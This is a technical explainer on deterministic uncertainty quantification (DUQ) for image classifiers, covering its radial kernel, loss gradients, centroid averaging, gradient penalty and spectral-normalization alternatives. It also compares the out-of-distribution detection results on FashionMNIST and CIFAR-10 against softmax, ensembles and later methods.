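The theorems about remote inputs leave open whether a deep network with a radial output can learn as well as one with softmax. In 2020 van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two such networks, each for ten classes, to about the same accuracy as softmax networks. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), returns a label and a certainty after one run of one network. DUQ gives each class a Gaussian kernel and its own binary loss, and it moves each class's centroid to follow the average features of that class. It also includes a gradient penalty to discourage feature collapse, but the output layer works without the penalty, and the networks that matched softmax accuracy were trained without it.

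### The kernel

For an input $x$ and a class $c$, DUQ computes

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{u_c}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad u_c = \frac{1}{n}\,\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2$$

The feature extractor turns the input into $f(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. Each class has a learned $n \times d$ matrix $W_c$, which turns those features into $n$ new numbers, and a centroid $e_c$, which is also a list of $n$ numbers. Dividing the squared distance between $W_c f(x)$ and $e_c$ by $n$ gives $u_c$, the mean squared distance per dimension, so the same length scale $\sigma$ has a similar meaning whether centroids have 10 dimensions or 512.

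With $\sigma = 0.1$, the denominator $2\sigma^2$ is 0.02. A mean squared distance of 0.02 gives a kernel value of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and one of 0.1 gives $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. In 512 dimensions, these mean squared distances correspond to Euclidean distances of 3.2 and 7.2.

The network predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its certainty. Suppose an input has mean squared distances of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.15 from three centroids. The kernel values are 0.78, 0.007 and 0.0006, so the network picks the first class with a certainty of 0.78. If the distances were 0.12, 0.15 and 0.2, it would still pick the first class, but with a certainty of 0.002, which any sensible threshold would reject. DUQ does not divide the kernel values by their sum over the classes, so the distance does not cancel as it does in a softmax.

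*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines DUQ's uncertainty as one minus the largest kernel value. This ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of the kernel value itself, so it leads to the same rejections. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns readers about a plot in the DUQ paper whose axis is labelled "kernel distance" but shows the kernel value, which is high for inputs close to a centroid.

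LeNet-5 compared one feature vector with ten codes. DUQ instead computes a separate vector from the features for each of the ten classes and compares it with that class's centroid, so each class has its own space for measuring distance. Two classes can have numerically identical centroids without conflict, because $W_c f(x)$ differs between classes. Local matrix LVQ and the deep-RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues have similar flexibility.

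Using a separate matrix for each class adds many parameters. The training code that van Amersfoort (2020) published as *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)* uses 512 features and 512-dimensional centroids for CIFAR-10, so the ten matrices hold 2.6 million numbers, compared with about 5,000 in a linear head. The parameter count also grows in proportion to the number of classes.

As in the deep-RBF networks, an input's feature vector can also change by any amount in a direction that $W_c$ maps to zero without changing $K_c$. Even an extractor that preserved distances perfectly would not prevent this, because the head would discard the difference.

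### The loss and its gradients

DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the binary cross-entropies:

$$L = -\sum_c \Big[\,y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\Big]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conceded in 2021 that this one-against-the-rest loss does not extend to regression, where the network predicts a quantity rather than a class.

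For the correct class $y$, the logarithm undoes the exponential:

$$-\log K_y = \frac{u_y}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is LeNet-5's squared-distance penalty, up to a constant. Its derivative with respect to $u_y$ is $1/2\sigma^2$ at every distance, so the pull towards the correct centroid does not saturate. In one dimension with $\sigma = 1$, at six units from the centroid, the logarithm gives a gradient of 6, while squared error on a Gaussian output gives almost none.

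For a wrong class the loss is $-\log(1-K_c)$, and here the exponential stays:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_c}\big[-\log(1-K_c)\big] = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{K_c}{1-K_c}$$

The minus sign means that training increases the distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the two derivatives have these sizes:

| Mean squared distance | Kernel value | Pull, if the class is right | Push, if the class is wrong |
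|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.90 | 50 | 475 |
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 50 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 50 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.002 |

An example very close to a wrong centroid gets a violent push, and one far away gets almost none. That is a sensible division of labour, since a distant wrong class is not causing any errors. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the features:

$$\nabla_f L = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\left[W_y^\top\big(W_y f - e_y\big) - \sum_{c\neq y}\frac{K_c}{1-K_c}\,W_c^\top\big(W_c f - e_c\big)\right]$$

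The first term is zero only when $W_y f$ reaches the centroid or when $W_y^\top$ maps the remaining difference to zero. DUQ's classification loss therefore already pulls $W_y f$ toward the centroid, so DUQ doesn't need the separate prototype loss of convolutional prototype learning.

The loss also rules out total collapse. If every input landed exactly on every centroid, every wrong class would have a kernel value of 1, which would make its loss term, $-\log(1-1)$, infinite.

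In their ICML slides, van Amersfoort and colleagues give a different account of the gradients. They say the gradient goes to zero when an example is far from the correct centroid, and they use this to motivate moving the centroids by averaging. This is true of a Gaussian output trained by squared error but, at least in theory, not of DUQ's own loss.

The slides' argument is stronger once rounding is taken into account. Van Amersfoort's code calculates the kernel value and then takes its logarithm. With $\sigma = 0.1$, single-precision arithmetic rounds the kernel value to zero once the mean squared distance exceeds about 2, and a kernel value of exactly zero passes no gradient back to the features. A centroid updated by averaging would still move towards such an example, so averaging may help in this case.

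### Moving the centroids

Gradient descent changes the extractor and the matrices $W_c$, but not the centroids. After each gradient step, DUQ runs the same batch through the updated network and adjusts two running quantities for each class:

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,b_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} W_c f(x_i)$$

Here $b_c$ is the number of examples of class $c$ in the batch. $N_c$ is therefore a moving average of that count and $m_c$ a moving average of the sum of their transformed features. The new centroid is the ratio

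$$e_c \leftarrow \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

The constant $\gamma$, usually between 0.99 and 0.999, sets how slowly the averages change.

In a one-dimensional example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the centroid starts at 0, with $N_c = 3$ and $m_c = 0$, and a batch contains examples of the class at 3, 4 and 5. The count stays at 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 3. The sum becomes 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, so the centroid moves to 0.12/3 = 0.04, one hundredth of the way to the batch mean of 4. Center loss with an update rate of 0.5 would have moved the centroid to 1.5.

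If the next batch contains no example of the class, both quantities shrink by the same factor. The count falls to 2.97 and the sum to 0.1188, but the ratio is still 0.04, so the centroid doesn't move. The lower count makes the centroid move further when the class next appears. After 100 batches without the class, $N_c$ is down to about 1.1, and a batch like the first one would move the centroid nearly three times as far. With 128 images per batch, a class is hardly ever missing from a batch if there are ten classes, but with a thousand equally common classes, any given class would be missing from 88% of batches.

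With $\gamma = 0.999$, the default in van Amersfoort's code, a centroid needs 693 batches to move half the distance to a new mean. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set is 390 batches, so this takes nearly two passes. A slow centroid gives the extractor a steady target early in training, but it always lags somewhat behind because the extractor changes at every batch.

Van Amersfoort's code starts the centroids at random positions and the counts at 12 or 13, close to the average of 12.8 examples per class in a batch with ten equally sized classes. Much smaller starting counts would let the centroids move erratically over the first few batches, and much larger ones would keep them near their random starting points for longer.

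### Where the rule comes from

The update comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), in which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues compress data by replacing each feature vector with the nearest entry in a learned dictionary, whose entries are not tied to classes. For fixed assignments, the mean of the vectors assigned to an entry is the position with the smallest total squared distance to them, and the moving average tracks that mean from small batches. They found that $\gamma = 0.99$ worked well.

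DUQ assigns each example to a centroid by its label instead of by a nearest-entry search. The mean of a class's examples minimises only the part of the loss that comes from those examples. The part that comes from examples of other classes would favour a centroid slightly farther from them. This effect is tiny once the classes are well separated, so the mean is close to the best position.

*Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) shows that the moving average is less different from gradient descent than it looks. Rearranging the update gives

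$$e_c \leftarrow e_c + \frac{1-\gamma}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(W_c f(x_i) - e_c\big)$$

where $N_c$ is the updated count. This is a gradient step on half the summed squared distance, with a learning rate of $(1-\gamma)/N_c$ that differs from class to class. The paper concludes that for learned dictionaries the moving average does not solve the problems of bad starting positions and of features that keep changing during training.

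The same algebra applies to DUQ, so no special property of averages can explain why its centroid updates are stable. These updates differ from ordinary end-to-end training of the prototypes in step size and in leaving out repulsion, since only a class's own examples move its centroid, as in center loss.

### Outward drift

The repulsion still acts on the features, and the centroids follow the features. If an example sits exactly on its own centroid and at a mean squared distance of 0.1 from a wrong one, the wrong class adds 0.007 to the loss. Doubling the mean squared distance cuts this to 0.00005. Moving further from the wrong centroid always lowers the loss, if only slightly, and no term in the loss keeps the classes as a whole compact. Features and centroids can therefore keep drifting outwards together.

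Van Amersfoort and colleagues prevent this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The slides describe it as a way to keep the centroids near the origin and stop them "exploding". Its effect on the centroids is indirect, because they are running averages and weight decay is not applied to them. In the published code, it acts on all the trained weights, including the matrices $W_c$. Smaller matrices give smaller values of $W_c f(x)$, and the centroids move towards the origin as they average these values.

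### Choosing the length scale

The search in van Amersfoort's code for FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing, tries six values of $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 1.0. It trains a network without the gradient penalty for each value and compares their accuracy on 5,000 of the 60,000 training images, which it holds back for this purpose. The default for CIFAR-10 is 0.1. The choice changes the kernel a great deal:

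| Length scale | Kernel value at a mean squared distance of 0.02 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Training can offset much of the effect of choosing a particular $\sigma$ by rescaling the features. If it multiplies every matrix and centroid by 10, the squared distances grow by a factor of 100, and the kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives exactly the values that $\sigma = 0.1$ gave before. So $\sigma$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the transformed features. The choice still matters because the starting weights and the weight decay favour some scales over others, and if $\sigma$ is badly matched to those scales, training has to move the features away from them.

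Choosing $\sigma$ by accuracy requires no unfamiliar inputs, but the value that trains the most accurate classifier may not be the best for rejection. Choosing $\sigma$ this way also does not make the kernel value a calibrated probability that an input is familiar. Changing $\sigma$ in a trained network alters every kernel value but not the predictions, the ranking of the inputs or the AUROC. A user therefore still has to choose a rejection threshold from data, and a threshold chosen for $\sigma = 0.1$ would be useless for $\sigma = 0.3$.

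The code also has an option, off by default, to learn a separate $\sigma$ for each class. Adaptive widths could cause collapse in LeNet-5, but DUQ's loss would discourage it because it penalizes values near 1 for wrong classes, which a very wide kernel would produce. With separate widths, however, the predicted class would no longer always be the one with the nearest centroid.

### Accuracy against softmax

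DUQ without the gradient penalty reached 92.4% accuracy on FashionMNIST, the same as a softmax network. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for softmax. DUQ's accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so the two output layers were about equally accurate.

This is better evidence about radial heads than Simard and colleagues' comparison with LeNet-5, because van Amersfoort's code for FashionMNIST uses the same feature extractor for the softmax network and DUQ. A radial head evidently does not reduce accuracy on these tasks, though both have only ten classes, with thousands of training images per class.

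Two students, Gao and Zeng (2021), reran the published code for their *Machine Learning (CS282) Final Project* and got 94.1% on CIFAR-10. This confirms that the code does what the paper reports, but it is not an independent implementation, and the class project was not peer-reviewed.

DUQ compared less favourably with softmax on a larger network. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and reported mean accuracies over 25 runs of 94.6% for DUQ and 95.98% for softmax. Van Amersfoort was one of the researchers, so inexperience with DUQ is unlikely to explain the gap. The gradient penalty may account for most of it, since their DUQ networks used the penalty, and in the original experiments it alone had lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

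### One score for ambiguity and novelty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use two overlapping Gaussian clusters to discuss which kinds of uncertainty DUQ captures. A simpler example has a single measurement $x$ and two equally common classes, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Both classes are equally likely at $x = 0$.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* describes DUQ's loss as a strictly proper scoring rule. This means that if a share $P$ of the examples at some point belong to class $c$, the expected loss there,

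$$-P\log K_c - (1-P)\log(1-K_c)$$

is smallest when $K_c = P$. At $x = 0$ both kernels should therefore equal 0.5. At $x = 1$ they should be 0.88 and 0.12, and at $x = 3$ they should be 0.998 and 0.002. Where there are training data, then, the loss asks the kernel values to measure ambiguity, exactly as softmax probabilities do.

At $x = 10$ there are practically no examples, so the loss sets no target. A low score there can come only from the shape of the kernel and an extractor that places the input far from both centroids. Suppose an unfamiliar input lands at a mean squared distance of 0.014 from one centroid and far from the other. With $\sigma = 0.1$, its kernel values are 0.5 and 0, so its certainty is 0.5, the same as for a thoroughly familiar input halfway between the classes.

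Van Amersfoort and colleagues treat the score as covering both ambiguity and novelty in their paper, but their slides list aleatoric uncertainty among the things DUQ cannot estimate, since one centroid per class "does not allow assigning a data point to multiple classes". The paper is right that ambiguity lowers the score, but a user who sees only a low score cannot tell whether ambiguity or novelty caused it.

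Mukhoti and colleagues explain the confusion geometrically. An ambiguous input lies between two centroids, and the kernel falls so quickly with distance that the input seems far from both. For instance, if two centroids in one shared space are a mean squared distance of 0.4 apart, the midpoint is at 0.1 from each and gets a kernel value of 0.007, which makes it look completely unfamiliar. For the midpoint to get 0.5 for both classes, the centroids would have to be only about 0.055 apart. DUQ's separate matrices remove this constraint, because an input can be moderately close to two centroids that lie in different spaces. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks use that freedom.

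The distinction matters when someone has to act on a rejection. Mukhoti and colleagues give the example of active learning, in which a program picks the inputs that people should label next. The network learns a lot from a label for a new kind of object, but very little from a label for a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8. A program that picks the inputs with the lowest DUQ scores may end up picking scrawls. CIFAR-10 has a similar problem, since some of its cats and dogs are impossible to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels.

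Mukhoti and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping two scores, softmax entropy for ambiguity and feature density for novelty. The implementation of DUQ in *probly*, a Python package of uncertainty methods by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), still produces a single score. It uses a $\sigma$ of 0.1, a $\gamma$ of 0.999 and 512-dimensional centroids.

Gao and Zeng tried to separate the two causes without retraining, by averaging the $k$ largest kernel values. With $k = 2$, the ambiguous input above keeps its score of 0.5, while the unfamiliar one drops to 0.25. The change raised the AUROC for telling clothing from handwritten digits from 0.94 to 0.97. But for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.864, and using $k = 4$ lowered it to 0.644.

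They suspect that the CIFAR-10 centroids are so far apart that the extra kernel values add nothing useful, but that does not fit the size of the drop. If the extra values were all close to zero, averaging would divide every score by the same number and hardly change the ranking. The house numbers must often have had larger second, third and fourth kernel values than the familiar photographs, which would happen if they landed near several centroids at once. With two classes, for example, a familiar photograph with kernel values of 1 and 0 averages 0.5, while a house number with 0.6 and 0.5 averages 0.55 and is ranked as more familiar.

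## The two-sided gradient penalty and the 2020 detection results

DUQ's classification loss trains the network to place familiar photographs near their class centroids, but does not prevent it from placing other images, such as house numbers, there too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore added a gradient penalty, a training term meant to make the network respond to changes in its input. With the penalty, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose from 0.861 to 0.927. The penalty hardly helped in their other image test, and they said they could not fully explain why it works.

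### Sensitivity against accuracy

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example of feature collapse in which only the first of two measurements, $x_1$, affects the label. The best classifier therefore ignores $x_2$ and treats the input (1, 1000) as familiar. They note that a generative model, which learns what the inputs look like, would detect the abnormal value.

Making a classifier sensitive to $x_2$ can make accurate classification harder, because the network must carry $x_2$ through its features even though it does not help predict the label. A designer who knows that some change to the input should not matter can build that knowledge into the network, as convolutional networks do for shifts of an image. For other changes, better rejection may reduce accuracy.

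### The two penalties

For each training image, DUQ adds this term to the classification loss:

$$\lambda\left[\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \sum_c K_c$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the sum of the kernel values changes as that pixel value changes. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A one-sided version punishes only gradients longer than 1:

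$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)$$

| Length of the gradient | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56λ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9λ | 3λ |

Both the one-sided and two-sided penalties discourage a network whose output changes sharply when the image changes slightly. This smoothness helps the network generalise, but a network with the same output for every input is also perfectly smooth, and its one-sided penalty is zero. Its two-sided penalty is λ on every image, because its gradient is zero everywhere.

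Penalties on the input gradient go back to 1992, when Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used one to improve generalisation by pushing the gradient towards zero. The two-sided form came from 2017 work on Wasserstein GANs, a type of network that generates images. Later studies found the one-sided form better for those networks, but van Amersfoort and colleagues found the two-sided form essential for their own model.

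### What the penalty leaves unconstrained

The penalty acts on the gradient of a single number, the sum of the kernels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072 pixel values, so the gradient at any image points in one direction in a 3072-dimensional space. A small step in any of the 3071 perpendicular directions leaves the sum almost unchanged, and the penalty does not force the features to change in those directions.

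In the two-measurement example, suppose that near a training example the sum of the kernels changes by 1 for each unit of $x_1$ and does not depend on $x_2$. The gradient is then (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so its length is 1 and the penalty is zero. Yet the network still ignores $x_2$ and gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), which is the case that motivated the penalty.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe their argument that the penalty prevents collapse as "speculative", because the penalty has no effect in directions orthogonal to the gradient. Collapse still seems mathematically possible, and they call for more work on why the penalty helps.

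A derivation from the kernel formula, rather than any measurement, suggests part of an answer. Let $\rho = \sqrt{u_c}$ be the root mean square distance from an example to its centroid, and let $s$ be how fast $\rho$ changes when the input moves in its most sensitive direction. If the other kernels are negligible, the gradient has length

$$\|\nabla_x K_c\| = \frac{\rho\, s}{\sigma^2}\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}$$

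At the centroid, $\rho = 0$, so the gradient is zero and the example's penalty is the full λ. The classification loss pulls training examples onto their centroid, but the penalty keeps them slightly off it, at a distance that depends on $s$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the gradient reaches length 1 at $\rho = 0.01$, where the kernel value is still 0.995. With $s = 0.2$, it reaches 1 only at $\rho = 0.06$, where the kernel value is 0.84 and the classification loss is noticeable. If $s$ is below about 0.165, the gradient cannot reach 1 at any distance.

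The network can therefore easily satisfy both terms by making its features steeper, and the closer an example lies to its centroid, the steeper they must be. This would encourage sensitivity in at least one direction around each training image, but not necessarily in a direction in which unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones.

Summing the kernels can also cancel their gradients. On a line with class points at −1 and +1, one kernel rises at the midpoint exactly as fast as the other falls, so the sum is flat there. An ambiguous training example at the midpoint therefore incurs the full penalty of λ, even though each kernel changes strongly with the input.

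### Alternatives that failed

The penalty could apply to the gradients of $f(x)$ or of the separate kernel values instead of the sum of the kernels, because features that are sensitive to the input would be enough for distance rejection. Both are vectors, and finding all their gradients takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore estimated the size of these gradients from random projections, which combine a vector's entries into one number using random weights. The estimates gave good results on a toy dataset, but not consistently. Using the same projection for a whole batch reduced the noise and worked on the toy data, but the results on larger datasets were unsatisfactory. They kept the sum because its gradient can be computed without a random estimate.

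Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried an invertible feature extractor, which never maps two different inputs to the same point because the input can be recovered exactly from the features. It too succeeded on the toy data, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty. Invertible networks also need a lot of memory because they cannot discard anything by downsampling. The failure led them to think that reducing the number of dimensions is an important reason deep classifiers work, which would be a problem for any method that tries to preserve every distance.

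### Two moons

The two moons toy dataset has two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one per class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on 1000 points and coloured the plane by the networks' certainty at each location.

Without a penalty, DUQ had patches of high certainty that extended beyond the crescents into regions far from the data, and the one-sided penalty did not reduce this problem. With the two-sided penalty and $\lambda = 1$, certainty was high on the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. An ensemble, which trains several softmax networks and averages their predictions, had high uncertainty only along the boundary between the classes. Its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary, so their predictions did not differ elsewhere.

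These pictures are the clearest evidence that the lower side of the penalty matters, but they come from a problem with two-dimensional inputs. The gradient there covers one of only two independent directions, while for a CIFAR-10 image it covers one of 3072. Success on the two-dimensional problem is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works on photographs.

### FashionMNIST against MNIST

For the first image test, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers on FashionMNIST and used MNIST digits as the unfamiliar inputs. For batch normalisation, they used averages from the training data, because averages from a test batch made up entirely of digits would have made the digits easier to detect.

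| Method | AUROC, clothing against digits |
|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 |
| DUQ with λ = 0.05 | 0.955 |
| Likelihood ratio of generative models | 0.994 |

Nearly all of DUQ's advantage over softmax comes from its output layer and loss. The penalty raised AUROC by 0.007, which is about the spread between repeated runs. Stronger penalties lowered AUROC below its value without a penalty, to 0.932 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The generative method did much better than DUQ, but its figure comes from an earlier paper that used different networks requiring more computation.

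Accuracy could not guide the choice of $\lambda$, since the penalty may reduce accuracy, and choosing by the score on MNIST would have used the test's own unfamiliar inputs. "Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network" instead chose $\lambda$ with a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. The value that scored best on NotMNIST also scored best on MNIST, which the paper presents as support for the procedure. This support is weak because, to three decimals, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ tied on NotMNIST at 0.946, with a spread of 0.014 to 0.018 between runs, and choosing $\lambda = 0.5$ would have lowered the MNIST score to 0.932.

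A more realistic test mixed the clothing and digits, rejected the most uncertain inputs, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every accepted digit as an error. DUQ again did better than the ensemble, although the ensemble was more accurate on clothing alone, before any rejection (93.6% versus 92.4%).

### CIFAR-10 against house numbers

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger feature extractor, ResNet-18, and images of house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar inputs. The spreads in the table are standard deviations over repeated runs.

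| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|
| DUQ without penalty | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| One softmax network | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.933 ± 0.008 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.941 |

Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, so a radial output layer does not guarantee better rejection, even when it classifies as accurately as softmax. The penalty raised DUQ's score by 0.066, which put it 0.021 above softmax and roughly level with an ensemble of three to five networks. Gao and Zeng's score of 0.916 is about halfway between the softmax score and the published DUQ score.

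Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more here because images within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much. To map photographs of a sitting frog and a leaping frog to the same centroid, the extractor must discard many differences between them, and it may also discard the differences that would identify a house number as unfamiliar. This is plausible, but the experiment does not include a softmax network trained with the same penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty helps only with a radial head or would have helped the softmax network as well.

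With the penalty, most CIFAR-10 test images had kernel values very close to 1, while the values for the house-number images were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Many house-number images were therefore far from every centroid, but some were still close to a centroid. On a mixture of the two test sets, DUQ and the ensemble of five networks performed about equally well at every rejection rate.

This time they chose $\lambda$ without any unfamiliar data. They measured how well the kernel value separated right from wrong answers on held-out CIFAR-10 images, and found that a penalty chosen this way also worked well for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar. This is more practical because nobody has sample pictures of a disease that has not yet appeared. But it selects for detecting ordinary mistakes, and experiments with learning vector quantization had shown that a score can detect mistakes well without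 measuring distance.

### The cost in time and accuracy

On van Amersfoort and colleagues' graphics card, a softmax network took 21 seconds to train for one epoch, a single pass through CIFAR-10. DUQ took 27 seconds without the penalty and 103 seconds with it. Over their 75-epoch schedule, that is 26 minutes for softmax and more than two hours for DUQ with the penalty. The penalty is slow because it contains a gradient with respect to the image, which training must differentiate again with respect to the weights.

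Training an ensemble of five networks takes 105 seconds per epoch, so DUQ saves almost no training time. Once trained, DUQ classifies an image in about a quarter of the time the ensemble needs, though it takes about 25% longer than one softmax network.

The penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one percentage point, leaving it two points behind the ensemble, which reached 95.2%. On FashionMNIST, $\lambda = 0.05$ did not lower accuracy, and $\lambda = 1$ lowered it by half a point.

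### Spectral normalization

A different constraint appeared in the same month as the final DUQ results were circulating. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, used the structure of residual networks, whose blocks compute $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ never changes by more than $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha < 1$, it cannot cancel the change in $x$, and

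$$(1-\alpha)\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le (1+\alpha)\|x-x'\|$$

To limit $g$, they estimate each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and scale the matrix down whenever the norm exceeds a chosen limit. This spectral normalization needs no second differentiation. Unlike the gradient penalty, the inequality covers every direction and every pair of inputs. But the bounds multiply from block to block, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the network may shrink a distance by a factor of up to about 1000 or stretch it by a factor of up to about 58.

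Liu and colleagues object that a two-sided penalty could force $g$ to zero, because a block can meet the required slope of 1 by passing on its input unchanged. The objection applies better to a penalty on each block than to DUQ's penalty, which acts only on the sum of the kernels at the end of the network.

Their method, SNGP, combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output layer, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is also 1 for a perfect score:

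| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | Against house numbers | Against CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 94.7% |
| Gaussian process layer, no constraint | 0.976 | 0.887 | 95.9% |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 95.9% |

It is unclear which output layer the DUQ row represents. Liu and colleagues list a radial layer in their summary of methods, but describe DUQ as based on a Gaussian process layer in their discussion of the results. A longer account of SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reports replacing DUQ's radial layer with a Gaussian process because the radial layer was hard to optimise with many classes. If the 2020 runs did the same, the three rows differ mainly in the constraint, and the gradient penalty did no better than no constraint.

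### Second thoughts in 2021

In their 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues gave up the penalty. They describe it as easy to implement but only a soft constraint, slow to compute and difficult to optimise, with results that depend on its weight in the loss. They found spectral normalization faster and more effective in practice. Their new method, DUE, combines it with another kind of Gaussian process output. They compared the methods on a Wide ResNet, using CIFAR-10 and house numbers again:

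| Method | Training time relative to softmax | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |

DUQ's lead over softmax had shrunk to 0.008. In the 25-run comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, DUQ scored 0.937, slightly behind softmax at 0.944. Their own method kept a softmax head, added spectral normalization and fitted a Gaussian to each class's features after training. It scored 0.979, which suggests that a classifier can use distance to reject unfamiliar inputs well without training a radial head.

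The proof behind spectral normalization does not cover these networks either. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, point out that the networks reduce the number of dimensions, and no such mapping can preserve all distances even approximately. If 3072 pixel values become 512 features, at every image there are at least 2560 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Someone can take many such steps, recalculating the directions each time, and end up far from the original image with nearly the same features. Practitioners also usually set the spectral norm limit above 1 because this works better. DUE uses 3, for which the inequality gives no lower bound.

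Smith and colleagues partly explain why the method works anyway. Downsampling in a convolutional network discards fine detail but keeps coarse patterns. They prove that, under certain conditions, a residual block with a limited $g$ preserves the coarse differences between two images. The result requires the differences to be mainly coarse to begin with and to remain so at every layer before downsampling, but they do not prove that this holds. Two images that differ only in fine texture could therefore still be mapped to the same features.

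Spectral normalization also needs residual connections, as *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes, while the gradient penalty works with any architecture. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) raises the same objection and adds that both constraints may still discard useful information about individual inputs. Some researchers nevertheless switched to spectral normalization because of training problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), for example, attributes DUQ's failure to converge on larger datasets to the gradient penalty.

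### Bounds built into the network

In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) replaced DUQ's penalty with a network whose sensitivity has fixed limits. A penalty can't guarantee such limits, because training may end without satisfying it. Limits set layer by layer, as in spectral normalization, tend to be loose. When Kinoshita and Toyoizumi used spectral normalization to fit the line $y = 50x$, the network matched it only when they set the allowed slope to about 100.

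Their network learns a convex function $F$ and computes

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y\,\big[\,y\cdot x - F(y)\,\big] + \alpha x$$

In one dimension, the best $y$ is the point where the slope of $F$ equals $x$. By construction, the slope of $F$ rises by at least $1/\beta$ per unit increase in $y$, so increasing $x$ by 1 increases $y$ by at most $\beta$ and never decreases it. Adding $\alpha x$ puts the slope of $f$ between $\alpha$ and $\alpha + \beta$. In more dimensions, the same limits apply to the ratio of output distance to input distance across the whole network.

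On two moons, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, this version of DUQ was certain in a tighter region around the crescents than the version with the penalty. For the test on FashionMNIST, the averages over five runs were:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC against digits | AUROC against letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| DUQ with built-in bounds | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |

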